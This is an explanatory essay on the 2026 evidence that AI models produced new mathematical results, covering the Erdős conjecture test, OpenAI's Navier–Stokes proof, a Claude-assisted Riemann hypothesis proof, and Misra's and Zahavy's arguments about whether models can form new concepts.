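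To find out whether a result came from the model, outsiders need to know what people told it. Companies often don't publish this. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, listed four weaknesses of such evidence in a 2026 lecture:

- Companies announce successes but not failures.
- They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost.
- Skilled users may have steered the model towards the answer.
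- Part of the solution may already have been in the literature.

A claim that a model discovered something new can be false if people steered the model to the result or if someone had already published it. Unreported failures and costs don't make the claim false, but they make it hard to estimate how often a model succeeds.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom addressed most of these weaknesses by fixing the problems and the budget before the test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures to prove or disprove from 652 open problems on his website, picking those he considered most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, with no human guidance. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics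 papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Over all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each one solved:

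| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only problems 74 and 126 count towards the official score. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers calculated costs using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's failed attempts in the official test therefore cost about $550 each. Because this was more than the intended budget, the failures are slightly stronger evidence of the model's limits.

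Astra's chance of success varied greatly between problems. It solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures produced no solution. With a 2% chance of success on each of those attempts, Astra would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had reached about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the largest number in a sufficiently large set can be below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small.

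The proof constructs a sequence of matrices, which are grids of numbers, and obtains the sets from them. It does not show how large the sets must be, though Bloom thinks that with a little more work it could. While trying to understand the argument, he reformulated it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this version more natural.

Astra could not have copied these solutions, because nobody knew of any when the test began. Some of its repeated solutions to the same problem also differ. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. They believe the two disproofs of problem 1 are essentially the same. A model reciting one memorised proof would not produce different arguments for problems 74 and 126.

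They are more cautious about whether the ideas are original. Solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and even a famous problem may need only a small change that everyone had missed. Experts can take a long time to distinguish such solutions from ones that introduce a new concept. The test therefore provides good evidence that a result is new to the world, but not that its concepts are new.

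The score of two out of 68 was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month.

### OpenAI's results from August to October

In August 2026, OpenAI published Astra's solutions to ten open problems, with Lean proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that the company had tried other major problems without success but did not disclose how many. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces once people knew which problems to try. The older models may have had this ability for some time before anyone asked the right question,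 although knowing that a problem is solvable is itself a useful hint.

The next announcement concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smoothly moving fluid can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer, as it does for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a model more capable than Astra found such a breakdown:

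1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents, which are copies of the model that can use tools and exchange messages, to work on all the open ones. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it.
2. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an easier version without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid.
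3. The researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then collected the most useful insights and passed them on.
5. About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a proof. Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

The work on this problem took about 130 billion output tokens. A person would need about 2,200 years to read them at the reading speed in LeCun's lecture. They would cost $1.3 million at the earlier illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. The model could therefore use an enormous amount of computation on one question, however little it used for each token.

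Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The 166-page manuscript is hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who worked on the AlphaEvolve experiments, told NPR it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

The result is also narrower than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI's solution has a smooth external force acting on the fluid. The official rules allow this, but many mathematicians regard the version without a force as the real problem (Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*). On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a proof of that version, also with help from AI. When Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* described the proof later that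 month, the team had not released a numerical calculation it depends on, and nobody else had checked the proof.

How much OpenAI's system owed to other people is disputed. The rumours it followed were about work by Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had solved the version without viscosity but with an external force. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before it was released. It also says that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out. The two teams proved different results by different methods, which makes copying less plausible. But OpenAI's researchers chose the problem and repeatedly redirected the agents, so the Navier–Stokes proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than Astra's Erdős solutions are.

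On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many have Lean proofs, but the company warned that the others could contain errors, so 722 is not a count of discoveries. Even when a manuscript has a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement is the intended one and that the result is new. The solutions to problems in the Erdős set are easier to assess because Bloom had already selected these problems as open and important.

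### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result of the year concerns prime numbers. The Riemann zeta function takes in a complex number, whose two parts give a point on a plane, and returns another complex number. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the points where the function returns zero lie on one vertical line, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a standard estimate.

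In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude was asked to "take a real stab at the Riemann hypothesis". It failed, but Anthropic reports that it made progress on a related question, raising the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The paper on the result names Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification, but says that a person "guided the investigation". Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

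On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had developed with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

- Experts had already examined the formal statement, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library.
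- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly this statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some by other developers in different programming languages.

The Clay Institute has not yet accepted the solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, in early December, the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era". The delay is not evidence of an error in the proof.

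It is less clear how much credit belongs to Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. One was the length of a chain of theta lifts, a kind of mathematical transformation. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) says Claude suggested setting this length to the square root of X, a quantity in the argument.

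Alpöge says that he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", so he can hardly have been their source. Individual steps may have come from published mathematics, but the full proof did not, since nobody had proved the hypothesis before. A language model therefore contributed essential parts of a new result, although a person chose the direction.

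### Research without a proof checker

Credit for a discovery is harder to assign in experimental science. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the result would have looked new in a search of published papers even though the group had supplied much of it. Scientists could determine how much Claude contributed by comparing the final claim with the group's earlier findings and its messages to Claude. Until someone does this publicly, the enzyme system is poor evidence that a model made a discovery.

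Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested models on questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

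Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be strict when they judge an answer that competes with their own. But the failure is consistent with the earlier evidence on search. A proof attempt ends when the checker accepts it, whereas an open-ended study requires the researcher to decide what to measure, which explanation to pursue and when the evidence is good enough. The discoveries in mathematics don't show that models can make these decisions well.

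### Misra's thought experiment

Some critics accept that models can find new results but argue that they cannot produce new concepts. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, made this argument in *Language models* (2025), a year before the results of late 2026. He imagines a model trained only on physics from before 1915 and given unlimited computation, and predicts that it would never derive Einstein's relativity. In his view, it could refine Newton's theory and connect existing results, but could not "reject absolute time and propose spacetime".

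His reasoning has three parts:

1. Transformers approximate Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts these probabilities as evidence comes in. In his group's controlled tests, the match was within 0.1 bits.
2. Such a system moves around within an existing conceptual structure.
3. Relativity required a new structure, so the system could not have reached it.

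Bayesian inference does not by itself imply a fixed structure. A hypothesis with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, but one that starts at one in a trillion can end up near certainty. Misra's conclusion therefore follows only if relativity starts at zero. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, including Einstein's papers. With unlimited computation, random sampling would eventually produce them, though perhaps nobody would recognise them among the nonsense. His prediction is more plausible for a realistic amount of computation, but then it concerns how likely a model is to produce relativity, not whether the architecture allows it.

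The date in the example is also too late for the concept he names. Einstein abandoned absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski introduced spacetime in 1908, so training data on physics up to 1914 would include both. It would lack the final equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, but it could include the 1913 draft, which already contained most of the physical ideas. A fair test would have to use only text from before 1905.

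### Zahavy's argument premise by premise

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind who worked on AlphaProof, gives a more detailed version. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce between three kinds of inference:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | A rule and a case | A result | Rain wets the street. It rained, so the street is wet. |
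| Induction | Many cases and results | A rule | The street was wet after each of ten showers, so rain wets the street. |
| Abduction | A surprising result | A cause or a new rule that would explain it | The street is wet this morning, so it probably rained. |

Zahavy applies the distinction to general relativity:

1. Scientific discovery moves from experience to axioms, and then from axioms to consequences.
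2. Induction could not have supplied Einstein's axioms, because there was almost no evidence against Newton's theory.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them, because it needs axioms to start from.
4. Einstein reached them by abduction, using an imagined physical experience.
5. Language models have no physical experience and cannot simulate it.

He concludes that they are "structurally incapable" of this jump.

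To support the premise about induction, Zahavy points out that experiments had confirmed one of the main facts behind Newton's theory of gravity to about one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a small shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. The best-known confirmation of general relativity, the bending of starlight by the Sun, came years after the theory. A system designed only to reduce its prediction errors would have gained little by replacing Newton's theory.

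A language model, however, learns to predict text about physics, not the positions of planets. In the literature before 1915, Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, clearly conflicted with the newer theory of electromagnetism, which used fields. Zahavy says that this conflict motivated Einstein, and that a modern AI could plausibly find a related contradiction between electromagnetism and absolute time, but that finding an error is different from finding the right repair. That is true, but it makes the lack of data much less important to his argument.

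The premise about deduction is true by definition, but a system can propose axioms by other means and use deduction to reject the bad ones. Zahavy accepts part of this. He thinks a modern language model that started with Einstein's assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, and that current systems could in theory find mistaken assumptions by testing different subsets. He is more optimistic than Misra on this point. How far such a search could go depends on how likely the model is to propose the right axiom.

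The account of Einstein's method relies on his own recollections. He imagined a person in free fall, who would feel no weight. Someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall just as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

The final premise is the weakest, because even if Einstein needed bodily intuition, other routes to the same principle might not. Books describe falling, weight and acceleration at length, and a model can work through a thought experiment in words. Whether words are enough is an empirical question, but Zahavy's paper argues from one historical case and reports no experiment. He proposes combining language models with world models, which are simulated environments where a system can act and see the consequences.

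Zahavy regards the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abduction without the physical part. The solver sees two to five examples of a change to a coloured grid and must infer the rule. Leading models had solved about 98% of the first version by 2026, so inferring a rule from very few examples is no longer an obvious barrier. His case now depends mainly on the need for physical simulation.

He limits this proposal to the physical sciences and suggests that in mathematics the experience could come from formal systems. The proofs of 2026 are therefore consistent with his proposal, but they are evidence against any broader claim that a model without senses cannot do original work.

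### What would count as a new concept

General relativity also recombined earlier ideas. In Zahavy's own history, Einstein modelled his theory of gravity on field theories of electromagnetism and used the mathematics of curved space, with help from Marcel Grossmann. He took his description of matter and energy from Max von Laue and adapted an existing equation for Newtonian gravity. Even the equivalence principle connected the familiar facts that all bodies fall equally fast and that acceleration feels like weight.

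Goedecke's point about recombination therefore also applies to new concepts. If a combination of old ideas can't be a new concept, general relativity wasn't one either. A critic could answer that Einstein chose exceptionally well what to combine, and that no model has yet matched him. But that is a difference in quality, which could shrink as models improve.

There is also no agreed test for a new concept. If a new concept means new axioms, a proof accepted by Lean can never contain one, because the checkers allow only the standard axioms. That includes the Riemann proof, whose main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). By Boden's classification, these results are exploratory. But requiring only new axioms is a poor test, since a program can write down millions of pointless ones.

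A better standard might be whether other researchers adopt a model's definitions and find them useful. This would take years to apply, and mathematicians have only begun to study the proofs of 2026. Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof well enough to say whether it contains important new concepts or an enormous arrangement of familiar ones.

New concepts also often come from new questions. Adamczewski and Bloom say their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says discovering the statement of a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it. People chose the main problem in all the mathematical cases above, with the partial exception of Claude's August result, where Claude failed to answer the question it was given and then answered a related one.

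Misra's thought experiment suggests a more direct test. Researchers could train a model only on text from before a concept appeared and see whether it proposes the concept. They would have to remove later material, such as modern introductions to old books, and avoid hints in their prompts. Asking whether gravity could be a curvature of spacetime, for example, would give away most of the answer.

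Such models exist, but they are small. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained one version of Ranke-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on about 80 billion tokens of text from up to 1913, roughly half a percent of a modern collection of 15 trillion tokens. The model was built for historical research, and no published test shows it inventing a later scientific theory. If a model like this proposed the equivalence principle without hints, that would be strong evidence against Misra's and Zahavy's claims. A failure would be much harder to interpret, because modern models of the same size also fail at research that larger ones can do.
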